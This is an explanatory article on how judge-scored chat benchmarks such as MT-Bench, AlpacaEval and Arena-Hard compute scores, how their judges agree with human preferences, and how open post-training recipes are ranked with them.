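# LLM-judged chat benchmarks and the ranking of open post-training recipes

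## What judge-scored chat benchmarks are and how open post-training came to rely on them

Judge-scored chat benchmarks are tests in which one language model grades other models' answers to a fixed list of prompts. The best known are MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, both from 2023, and Arena-Hard, from April 2024. Each gives a chat assistant a single overall score, and a run costs roughly $10 to $25 per model. Academic and open-source groups use these scores mainly to compare training methods. If models trained with method A score higher than those trained with method B, researchers usually conclude that A is the better method. Much of the open literature's evidence since 2023 about which methods work best depends on this inference.

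### From a pretrained model to a chat assistant

A chat assistant begins as a base model, a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). This stage is called pretraining. The base model learns a great deal, but it continues a text in whatever way its training data make likely, which is often not what a user wants. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should know about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its replies about it.

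Post-training makes the selection, usually in two steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on prompts paired with good answers, and it learns to answer them. The answers need not come from people. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) describes using text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, to write 52,000 examples for less than 500 dollars, then fine-tuning LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on them.

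The second step, preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labelled with the one a person or another model preferred. These preferences are often easier to collect than well-written answers. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to predict the preferences. It then adjusts the assistant towards answers with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. RLHF is complex and often unstable, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a poorly trained reward model can badly affect everything that follows.

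Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in May 2023, drops the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The update is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

A post-training recipe is the data, methods and settings used in all these steps. With DPO, trying a recipe took little time and computing. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) reports training runs of two to four hours on 16 graphics processors. Testing whether a new recipe improved on the old ones became the slow and expensive part of the work.

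### Answers without an answer key

A program can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing letters, but this doesn't work for open-ended tasks such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii, which is one of the tasks in MT-Bench. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) say in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that reference answers help little with such tasks, because it is hard to collect a set diverse enough to cover all the valid replies. Evaluators therefore usually show someone two answers and ask which is better.

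Tests with an answer key were still available, but they missed differences between models that users noticed at once. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked LLaMA-13B, a base model, and Vicuna-13B, their own fine-tuned version of it, what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. The question came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Both models answered that the money supply increases. When asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA-13B repeated the phrase about the money supply three times, while Vicuna-13B wrote about borrowing costs, inflation and jobs.

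The scores show the same gap. LLaMA-13B scores 47.0 on MMLU, and a smaller 7B Vicuna, fine-tuned on a large set of conversations, scores 47.1. ("7B" means seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.) On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks the answers out of ten, LLaMA-13B scores 2.61 and the Vicuna model scores 6.00.

In another row of the same table, fine-tuning on only about 3,000 selected conversations raised the 7B model's MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, but its MMLU score only from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues interpreted this as the model quickly learning a style that GPT-4 rates highly. So MT-Bench detects a real difference that MMLU misses, but part of that difference may be style. Zheng and colleagues advised using both kinds of test, since no single benchmark in the table could determine which model was best.

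### Chatbot Arena and its ratings

The largest public source of human preferences is Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and then Arena. LMSYS, a research group that grew out of a multi-university collaboration, opened the site in the spring of 2023. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types a prompt and sees the answers of two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue for as many turns as they like, then votes for one of the two models, declares a tie or marks both as bad. Only then does the site reveal the models' names. By April 2025 the site had collected more than 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

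To turn votes into a ranking, the site at first used Elo ratings, a system from chess. If model A has rating a and model B has rating b, the probability that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Only the gap matters. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. Elo adjusts the ratings after every game, so the result depends on the order in which the votes arrive. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain why the site changed to the Bradley-Terry model, which suits statistical estimation better. It looks for the set of ratings that best fits all the votes together. The formula has the same shape in different units:

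P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

A gap of 1 on this scale gives the higher-rated model a 73% chance of winning and corresponds to about 174 Elo points. RLHF and DPO use the same formula during training, but to compare two answers instead of two models.

Arena has fresh prompts and real users, but it is too slow for a group that wants to compare dozens of training runs. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models, an average of about 8,000 per model, and was receiving 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day. At that rate, a new model would have needed four to eight days to reach the average, even if every vote had involved it.

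### How GPT-4 became the judge

In *Vicuna*, a blog post of 30 March 2023, LMSYS described fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Training the 13B model cost around $300. LMSYS claimed in the title that the model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with a note, marked by an asterisk, describing the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific".

GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, generated 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories. For each question, the team put Vicuna's answer and a competitor's answer in one prompt and asked GPT-4 to score both out of ten. Vicuna's scores added up to 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions.

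The 92% is hard to interpret. A ratio of marks makes sense only if zero marks means zero quality and the steps between marks are even, and nobody had shown either. By the same arithmetic, LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, had 74% of Vicuna's quality (513 points against 694). Vicuna's total also ranged from 638 to 704, depending on which model it was compared with. LMSYS conceded that the method was not yet rigorous and that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics. Still, the comparisons ranked ChatGPT first, followed by Vicuna, Alpaca and LLaMA, which looked plausible, and they needed no human graders.

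A Stanford group then applied the idea to training methods instead of finished chatbots. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues built a simulator in which language models replace human graders, both to supply preference data and to test the resulting models. The test set has 805 instructions from five existing collections, including Vicuna's 80 questions. The score is a win rate, which measures how often the simulated graders prefer the tested model's answer to that of a fixed baseline model, text-davinci-003.

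The group also checked the whole chain by training models on simulated preferences and ranking them with simulated graders, then doing the same with human preferences and human graders. The two rankings nearly matched. This is the most direct early support for ranking recipes by machine, because the test compared recipes rather than products. But it covered only six methods applied to one 7B model, and the humans were 16 crowd workers selected for agreeing with the researchers' own annotations.

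AlpacaEval, a simplified version of that test with a public leaderboard, followed in 2023. Its makers had designed the metric for use during development. Dubois and colleagues write in their 2024 length-control paper that its later use as a leaderboard exposed biases that model builders could exploit. AlpacaEval's documentation advises against relying on the benchmark for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model, and notes that it may favour style over factuality and does not measure risks.

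Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of 80 handwritten two-turn questions, in June 2023. Their paper popularised the term "LLM-as-a-judge" and reported that GPT-4 agreed with human voters about as often as the voters agreed with one another. Later authors could cite that finding to support using GPT-4 as a grader.

By the spring of 2024, MT-Bench distinguished poorly between strong models. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* introduced Arena-Hard to address this, using 500 demanding prompts that an automatic pipeline had picked from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries. According to the post, developers generally use benchmarks to choose between models, not to certify how good a model is, and a cheap proxy is good enough for that purpose.

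### What a run costs

LMSYS put the cost of evaluating one model at $10 for MT-Bench, $10 for AlpacaEval and $25 for Arena-Hard. An AlpacaEval run takes less than three minutes. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, 1,000 judgments cost $300 and took about ten hours with crowd workers, compared with $13.60 and 24 minutes with the original GPT-4 judge. In the AlpacaFarm study, a human evaluation of one model on the 805 instructions cost $242.

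These per-model costs add up in a methods paper. Comparing ten training variants on four starting models produces forty models. Running all three benchmarks on them would cost about 1,800 dollars at LMSYS's prices, while crowd workers would cost nearly 10,000 dollars for the AlpacaFarm instructions alone. At 8,000 Arena votes per model, the forty models would need 160,000 votes even if every vote compared two of them. That is two thirds of all the votes Arena had collected by January 2024. For a university group, the realistic alternative to a judge-scored benchmark was often a multiple-choice test that was insensitive to what the group was trying to improve.

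### The scores in the papers

The Zephyr paper, published in October 2023 by a team at the AI company Hugging Face, set the pattern for open post-training. The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open base model, on dialogues that GPT-3.5 had generated, then applied DPO to preference data in which GPT-4 had rated the answers. According to the abstract, the resulting model surpasses Llama2-Chat-70B, a model ten times its size, on MT-Bench; the scores in the main table are 7.34 and 6.86. In the same table, Llama2-Chat-70B leads on AlpacaEval, 92.66% to 90.60%.

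Tunstall and colleagues also tested the recipe by training with and without the DPO step. One pass of DPO raised the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 7.00 and the AlpacaEval score from 85.65% to 86.07%. They call this a large increase on both benchmarks, although the AlpacaEval scores have a standard error of more than one point. The first limitation they list is the use of GPT-4 as evaluator, because GPT-4 is known to favour verbose answers and models trained on its own output.

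A month later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, applied Zephyr's DPO settings to their Tülu 2 models, at sizes up to 70B. DPO added between 8.5 and 11.2 points on AlpacaEval, and the introduction lists this among the main findings, along with the best MT-Bench score of any open model. The full results are more mixed. At 7B, AlpacaEval rose from 73.9% to 85.1%, but MT-Bench (6.30 to 6.27) and MMLU (50.4 to 50.7) barely changed. At 70B, AlpacaEval also rose, but the average over all seven tests fell from 73.8 to 72.1, largely because the score on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, dropped from 53.6 to 35.8.

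By 2024 the benchmarks had moved from supporting evidence to the centre of the argument. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting model. It scores an answer by the average log probability of its tokens and asks the preferred answer to win by a set margin. The abstract states the advantage over DPO as up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 (the second version, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and baseline) and up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. The main table ranks SimPO and eight other methods on four starting models. These are the results for one of the four, Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

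| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | Arena-Hard, win rate (%) | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 22.3 | 8.1 |
| RRHF | 31.3 | 26.5 | 7.9 |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9 | 26.2 | 8.1 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 32.6 | 8.0 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 30.5 | 8.3 |
| CPO | 28.9 | 28.8 | 8.0 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 26.4 | 8.2 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 25.8 | 8.0 |
| R-DPO | 41.1 | 33.1 | 8.0 |
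| SimPO | 44.7 | 33.8 | 8.0 |

SimPO leads the first two columns but scores slightly below its starting model in the third. Meng and colleagues attribute the small differences on MT-Bench to chance, given its scoring method and small number of questions. They consider the other two benchmarks more meaningful because those separate the methods. That is reasonable, but a benchmark can separate methods clearly and still rank them in the wrong order. The order also changes with the starting model. CPO has the lowest AlpacaEval 2 score of the nine methods on the Mistral base model, but on Mistral-Instruct it beats SimPO on Arena-Hard, 22.6% to 21.0%. Meng and colleagues suspect this is because CPO's answers are about 50% longer than SimPO's.

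The paper includes one check against human voters. Training Google's Gemma-2-9B with SimPO raised it from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena and made it first among models under 10B parameters. These ranks compare the SimPO model with the original Gemma, so they are good evidence that users preferred the trained model, but they do not show that DPO on the same data would have done worse. The SimPO model scored 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 55.0% for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

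Later papers tend to repeat the conclusion without the conditions behind it. *MDPO* (2025) introduces SimPO as one of the most popular preference methods and says that it outperforms DPO and other variants "significantly". The passage doesn't mention the judge, prompt set or starting model. It presents a difference in win rate on chat prompts, as judged by one version of GPT-4, as a general property of the algorithm, and the paper uses this as background for work on mathematical reasoning.

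### From a higher score to a better recipe

Written out, the inference runs: recipe A scores higher than recipe B, so A is the better recipe. It needs a number of premises that papers seldom state. If one of them fails, B is not thereby the better recipe; the score simply no longer decides between the two. In plain words, the premises are these:

1. The judge prefers the answers that people would prefer, and it puts models in the order in which people would put them.
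2. The difference between A and B is larger than chance alone would produce.
3. Another sensible choice of judge, baseline model or judging prompt would leave A ahead.
4. A did not win merely by giving longer answers or by using more headings and lists.
5. A did not gain from training on text by the judge or by a close relative of the judge.
6. A's training data did not include the test prompts or near copies of them.
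7. Nobody shaped A's answers to trick the judge.
8. A's higher score reflects greater ability, and not just the manner of a more capable model.
9. The judge notices factual errors, unsafe advice and flattery, and marks them down.
10. Other researchers can obtain the same score later, even after the company behind the judge has changed or withdrawn it.
11. The benchmark is still hard enough to separate the models in question.

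## How MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compute a score

MT-Bench reports an average grade between 1 and 10, while AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard report a win rate against a baseline model. The two win rates come from different prompts, baselines and arithmetic, so they aren't interchangeable. Even with the same answers and a perfectly consistent judge, changing the scoring rule can change which recipe ranks higher.

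### Three ways to grade an answer

Zheng and colleagues tested three judging methods. In single-answer grading, the judge receives a prompt and one answer and grades the answer. In pairwise comparison, it receives a prompt and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Reference-guided grading adds a worked solution to either of these formats.

A grade describes one answer on its own, so two bad answers can both get a 2. A comparison records only which answer won or that they tied, so it doesn't show that both were bad. Grading also requires fewer judgments when there are many models. Forty models need 40 sets of grades, whereas comparing every model with every other takes 780 sets of comparisons. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard avoid this growth by comparing each model only with the baseline, so researchers must infer which of two recipes is better from how each did against the baseline.

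Grades have the drawback of being coarse. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade first-turn answers one at a time, converted the grades into comparisons, and checked these against GPT-4's direct comparisons. The two methods agreed 97% of the time when both produced a winner, but only 70% of the time with ties included, because separate grades often come out equal. Zheng and colleagues also expect grades to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes, because a new judge may be stricter or more lenient overall.

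Neither a single verdict nor a single grade records why an answer is better. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) illustrates this with two answers on how to get the smell out of gym shoes. A reader could reasonably prefer one for its extra ideas and detail, or the other for being short.

Reference answers address a different problem: the answers a judge is grading can mislead it. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a customer buys five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. The total is $280, which GPT-4 got right when it solved the problem by itself. When judging an assistant's answer of $295, however, it wrote out the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, added them up to $295 and declared the assistant right.

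On ten maths questions, with each pair of answers judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. This fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve each problem before judging, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution that GPT-4 had written earlier without seeing the assistants' answers. Because the judge writes the reference itself, the reference helps only with problems the judge can solve.

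### MT-Bench: an average of 160 grades

MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, information extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has a follow-up. One question asks for a travel post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks the model to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A maths question defines f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), which is 0. Its follow-up asks for a value of x at which f(x) = 0, so a correct answer to the first part already shows that x = 2 works.

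In MT-Bench, the tested model answers 80 questions and 80 follow-ups, and GPT-4 grades each of the 160 answers from 1 to 10. The grading instructions list six factors: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They don't weight the factors or describe what separates a 6 from an 8. GPT-4 writes a short explanation before giving the grade. For some questions, such as the maths ones, it also sees a reference answer, and the only factors are correctness and helpfulness.

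For a follow-up question, GPT-4 sees the whole conversation but grades only the second answer. Zheng and colleagues also tried splitting the two turns into separate prompts, but GPT-4 then confused the two assistants' answers. In one case, the user asked an assistant for a concrete plan for its second example, an activity based on a painting by Dalí. GPT-4 mistakenly referred to the other assistant's second example, which was about the Mona Lisa, and ruled against the assistant that had followed the user's request.

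The published score is the sum of the grades divided by 160, so one extra mark on one answer raises it by about 0.006. DPO raised Zephyr's score from 6.64 to 7.00, which is equivalent to about 58 extra marks across the 160 answers.

An average of this kind cannot show where a model is weak. A recipe that raises a model's writing score and lowers its maths score by the same amount leaves the MT-Bench score unchanged. Zheng and colleagues also give win rates by category, where Vicuna-13B is close behind GPT-3.5 in the humanities (47.5% to 53.8%) but far behind in maths (18.0% to 63.8%).

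### AlpacaEval: an average of 805 preferences

AlpacaEval's instructions come from Self-Instruct, Open Assistant, the Vicuna questions, the Koala chatbot's test queries, and Anthropic's dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness. According to Dubois and colleagues, the makers chose the set to represent what people typed into Alpaca's public demo. Win rates on the set closely track win rates on instructions from that demo (R² = 0.97). But the demo's visitors were trying out a small model in early 2023, and *AlpacaEval*'s documentation warns that the set may not represent advanced uses of stronger models. Most of the prompts are short. They average 165 characters, or about two sentences, according to EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, and there are no follow-up questions.

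AlpacaEval 1 uses text-davinci-003 as its baseline, as the AlpacaFarm study did. AlpacaFarm capped answers at 300 tokens. AlpacaEval raised the limit to 2,000 and regenerated the baseline's answers, so scores from the two tests are not comparable. For each instruction, GPT-4 ranks the tested model's answer and the baseline's by preference. The tested model gets 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 if the two answers are identical. The win rate is the average of these scores over the 805 instructions, times 100.

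The software randomizes the order of the two answers to counter position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues measured this bias on pairs of very similar GPT-3.5 answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65% of the pairs, and in most of the rest it favoured whichever answer came first. Over many prompts, random order spreads this error evenly between the tested model and the baseline, but any single verdict may still depend on the order.

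Version 2 of AlpacaEval changed the baseline, the judge and the way it counts wins. The new baseline is GPT-4 Preview, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and the judge is also GPT-4 Turbo. The makers wanted a harder benchmark because GPT-4 already won 95.3% of its comparisons in version 1. In version 2, GPT-4 scores 23.6%, and Alpaca-7B drops from 26.5% to 2.6%. The scores fell because the benchmark changed, so an AlpacaEval win rate means little without the version number.

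The new scoring method uses the judge's confidence. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then choosing one. In version 2, the judge answers with a single token that stands for one of the two answers. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains that the company's interface can return the logarithm of the chosen token's probability, along with those of up to five of the most likely tokens at that position. Raising e to the power of that logarithm gives the probability, so a value of −0.22 means about 80%. If the judge gives 80% to the token for the tested model's answer and 20% to the other, the tested model gets 0.8 for that instruction, instead of the 1 it would have got in version 1.

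Dubois and colleagues write the result as

win rate(m, b) = 100 × average over all instructions x of f(z_m, z_b, x)

where m is the tested model, b the baseline, z_m and z_b their answers, and f the probability that the judge prefers z_m. The score lies between 0 and 100. A model compared with itself gets 50, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 30 into 70.

A probability of 0.8 refers to the judge's next token. It doesn't mean that 80% of people would prefer the answer, or that the answer is better by some amount. The probability does preserve the difference between a near-even preference and a near-certain one, which version 1 discarded.

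Since 2024, the AlpacaEval leaderboard has by default shown a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. The estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to the judge's preferences, so averaging those preferences does not reproduce it.

### How BenchBuilder chose Arena-Hard's prompts

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, describe BenchBuilder, the pipeline that selected the prompts of Arena-Hard v0.1:

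1. From the initial 200,000 Arena prompts, the pipeline removes duplicates, conversations of more than one turn and prompts in languages other than English.
2. An OpenAI embedding model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts of similar meaning. A clustering algorithm then groups the prompts into about 4,000 topics.
3. GPT-4 Turbo checks each prompt for seven qualities and awards a point for each: a specific request, a need for specialist knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and a real-world application.
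4. The pipeline discards prompts with fewer than six points and topics whose average is below five. More than 500 topics remain.
5. It picks 250 of these topics at random and takes two prompts from each, which makes 500.

The greeting "Yo, what up my brother" scores zero out of seven. A question about who was US president in 1975 scores four, a physics problem about an accelerating aeroplane scores six, and a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video scores seven. In its launch post, LMSYS gives the cut-off for topics as an average of six rather than five. The two accounts may well be compatible, because removing every prompt below six leaves each remaining topic with an average of at least six.

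Scoring the prompts cost about $500. To check GPT-4 Turbo's labels, Li and colleagues compared them with the majority vote of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 200 prompts and found 85.6% agreement. Because this check used only language models, it doesn't show whether people would call the same prompts demanding.

Li and colleagues ranked twenty models using the Arena-Hard prompts, and again using two sets of 500 prompts drawn at random from Chatbot Arena. The ranking from the Arena-Hard prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with Chatbot Arena's own ranking, where 1 means the same order, compared with 0.65 and 0.73 for the random sets. Selecting the prompts therefore makes the benchmark better at ordering models. The improvement was similar when Llama-3-70B scored the prompts instead of GPT-4 Turbo.

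But the selection also narrows what the score measures. When GPT-3.5 scored 75,000 Arena prompts for the same seven qualities, only 17.9% reached six points. Arena-Hard leaves out the kinds of request that make up most Arena traffic and consists mainly of well-defined technical work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical fields.

### From 1,000 verdicts to Arena-Hard's win rate

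Arena-Hard v0.1 uses GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, as the baseline and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The judge is instructed to write its own answer to the prompt first, then compare both models' answers with its own and correct any mistakes. Next, it considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise, then whether it is creative where the task calls for it, and finally whether it leaves out important information. These instructions explicitly mention concision, unlike those in MT-Bench, which list depth and level of detail among the factors to consider.

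Having the judge write its own answer first resembles reference-guided grading but gives less protection, because the two models' answers are already in the prompt when the judge starts writing. With this arrangement, GPT-4 still accepted a wrong answer in 6 of 20 cases in Zheng and colleagues' maths test. In one case they describe, GPT-4 was told to solve the problem independently but reproduced an assistant's faulty solution step by step, then used it to mark the correct answer wrong.

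The judge ends with one of five verdicts: the first answer is significantly better, slightly better, about the same, slightly worse or significantly worse. It judges every prompt twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. If the judge simply prefers whichever answer comes first, the two verdicts cancel out.

Li and colleagues explain that large losses lower a model's score more than small ones, and a setting in the scoring code controls how much more. The code counts a "slightly better" verdict as one win, a "significantly better" verdict as three, and a tie as half a win for each side. It drops any verdict it cannot parse.

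The code then fits a Bradley-Terry model, as Chatbot Arena does, and converts each rating back into a probability of beating the baseline. This sounds more elaborate than it is. Every verdict involves the baseline, so each model's rating depends only on its own verdicts, and the best-fitting probability is exactly its weighted share of wins:

score = 100 × (3W + w + t/2) / (3W + w + t + l + 3L)

Here W and w are the numbers of significant and slight wins, t is the number of ties, and l and L are the numbers of slight and significant losses. Calculating the score through ratings gives the same result, but it is useful when researchers add further terms to the model, for example to adjust for answer length.

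The weights make a large difference to the score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a dataset of these verdicts, uses an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1, with 0.75 for a slight win and 1 for a significant one. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.685 there, apparently as a plain average, but 82.6% on LMSYS's leaderboard. Arena-Hard's rule counts a slight win as a whole win, so a model that is usually a little better than the baseline scores much higher than it would with plain averaging.

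The code computes a 95% confidence interval for each score by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of verdicts at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates all the scores. After 100 rounds, it reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Claude 3 Opus, for example, scores 60.4%, with an interval from 57.1% to 62.8%. The baseline's score is 50% by definition and has no interval.

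These intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. The code makes three copies of every "significantly better" verdict before it resamples, then draws the copies separately as if they were independent observations. It also draws the two verdicts on each prompt separately, although the second usually adds less information than a verdict on a new prompt would.

### The same answers under all the rules

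A small example with made-up figures isolates the effect of the arithmetic. Two recipes, A and B, produce models that answer the same five prompts, and the judge would give the baseline's answers a 7 every time. Recipe A's model is slightly better than the baseline on four prompts and fails badly on the fifth. Recipe B's model is excellent on two prompts and slightly worse than the baseline on three. The judge holds the same opinion of each answer throughout and expresses it in the form each benchmark requires:

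| Answers | Grade | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, prompts 1–4 | 8 each | 1 each | 0.75 each | slightly better |
| A, prompt 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.01 | significantly worse |
| B, prompts 1–2 | 10 each | 1 each | 0.95 each | significantly better |
| B, prompts 3–5 | 6 each | 0 each | 0.25 each | slightly worse |

The example leaves out MT-Bench's follow-up to each prompt, and its AlpacaEval 2 figures are before length control. For Arena-Hard, the five prompts give ten verdicts per model. A has eight slight wins and two significant losses, with total weights of 8 and 6. B has four significant wins and six slight losses, with total weights of 12 and 6.

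| Scoring rule | Recipe A | Recipe B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | (8 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 2) / 5 = 6.8 | (10 + 10 + 6 + 6 + 6) / 5 = 7.6 | B |
| AlpacaEval 1 | 4 / 5 = 80% | 2 / 5 = 40% | A |
| AlpacaEval 2 | (4 × 0.75 + 0.01) / 5 = 60.2% | (2 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.25) / 5 = 53.0% | A |
| Arena-Hard | 8 / (8 + 6) = 57.1% | 12 / (12 + 6) = 66.7% | B |

AlpacaEval 1 does not count the size of a win, so A's four narrow wins count for twice as much as B's two clear ones. AlpacaEval 2 reduces A's lead but does not eliminate it, because a probability cannot fall below zero. A loses only 0.24 more for its disastrous answer than it would have for a slightly worse one. In the MT-Bench average, A loses four marks more for the disastrous answer than for a slightly worse one, which is as much as it gained on the other four prompts together. B leads in Arena-Hard only because of the triple weight; on the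 evenly spaced scale, A would score 60% and B 55%.

In a direct comparison, B would win three of the five prompts (1, 2 and 5) because its answers have higher grades there, although AlpacaEval 1 gives A twice B's score. Which recipe is better depends on how much a user minds one very bad answer in five, and each benchmark's formula weights such an answer differently.

With real models, the prompts and baselines differ too. GPT-4-0314 scores 22.1% on AlpacaEval 2 before length control and 50% on Arena-Hard, where it is the baseline. Claude 3 Opus scores 29.0% and 60.4%, a lead of 6.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 10.4 on Arena-Hard.

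## Agreement with human preferences and with human arena rankings

These scoring rules all start from the judge's verdicts, so the scores can reflect human preferences only if the verdicts do. Researchers check this with two measures, and a judge can do well on one and badly on the other. Per-answer agreement is how often the judge and a person prefer the same answer in a comparison. Rank correlation is how closely the judge's ordering of a set of models matches the ordering people give.

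### Why a judge can be wrong on answers and right about models

The simplest measure of per-answer agreement is a percentage, but its meaning depends on how much agreement chance would produce. Two people tossing coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if the judge and the voter gave their verdicts independently, each at its usual frequencies. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If the judge and the voter each choose either side half the time, 70% agreement is a kappa of 0.40.

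For rank correlation, researchers mostly use Spearman's coefficient. With n models, and d the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Identical orders give 1 and exactly reversed orders give −1.

Now suppose that a judge contradicts people on 35% of prompts, at random. If people prefer a model to the baseline on a share p of the prompts, the judge will prefer it on 0.65p + 0.35(1 − p) of them, given enough prompts:

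| Model | People's win rate | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 56% |
| B | 60% | 53% |
| C | 50% | 50% |
| D | 40% | 47% |

The judge's kappa is only about 0.3, but it still ranks all the models in the correct order. Its errors shrink each gap between models from ten points to three, which makes the gaps harder to distinguish from noise.

When a judge is used to rank models, whether its errors favour one model matters more than how many it makes, so a judge that agrees with people more often can produce a worse ranking. Suppose people prefer model E to the baseline on 60% of prompts, and model F to the baseline on 55%. A judge that is always right about E but wrongly favours F on 10% of prompts agrees with people 95% of the time across both models. Yet it gives F a win rate of 65% and E 60%, which reverses their order.

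*AlpacaEval*'s documentation reports that GPT-4 with a prompt by LMSYS agreed with the majority of crowd workers on 65.3% of comparisons, while a rule that always picks the longer answer agreed on 62.2%. But when each ranked nine models, GPT-4's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the human one, and the length rule's had 0.27. The length rule's mistakes all favor models that write long answers. Nine models are too few for a reliable coefficient, as the documentation warns, but a gap this wide is hard to attribute to chance.

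### The "over 80%" figure

The best-known evidence on single answers comes from a human study that Zheng and colleagues ran for MT-Bench. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, and paid them $20 for judging 20 questions. The participants compared answers from six models, ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the same pairs in both orders. If its verdict changed with the order, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

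| MT-Bench comparisons | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| First answers, with ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Follow-ups, without ties | 85% | 82% | 50% |
| Follow-ups, with ties | 66% | 67% | 33% |

The "over 80%" agreement in the paper's abstract excludes ties. For the first answers, this removes 484 of 1,343 comparisons, or 36%. In some of these a person saw no difference, and in others GPT-4 contradicted itself.

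This filter makes inconsistent judges look better than they are. Zheng and colleagues also compared three judges on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%, so the three look similar. With ties, the figures are 64%, 53% and 54%. Claude and GPT-3.5 reversed themselves more often than GPT-4, and the filter dropped those comparisons instead of counting them as failures.

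Zheng and colleagues explain why GPT-4's 85% agreement with people, compared with 81% between people, does not show that GPT-4 judges better than a person. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Any judge that tends to side with the majority will therefore agree with people more often than the average person does. The paper gives a better ceiling, which is how often a person agrees with the majority verdict. For first answers, this is 90% without ties, close to GPT-4's 85%, and 81% with ties, well above GPT-4's 66%.

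Participants who disagreed with GPT-4 then saw its explanation. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. That could mean that many disagreements were close calls, or that a fluent explanation is persuasive.

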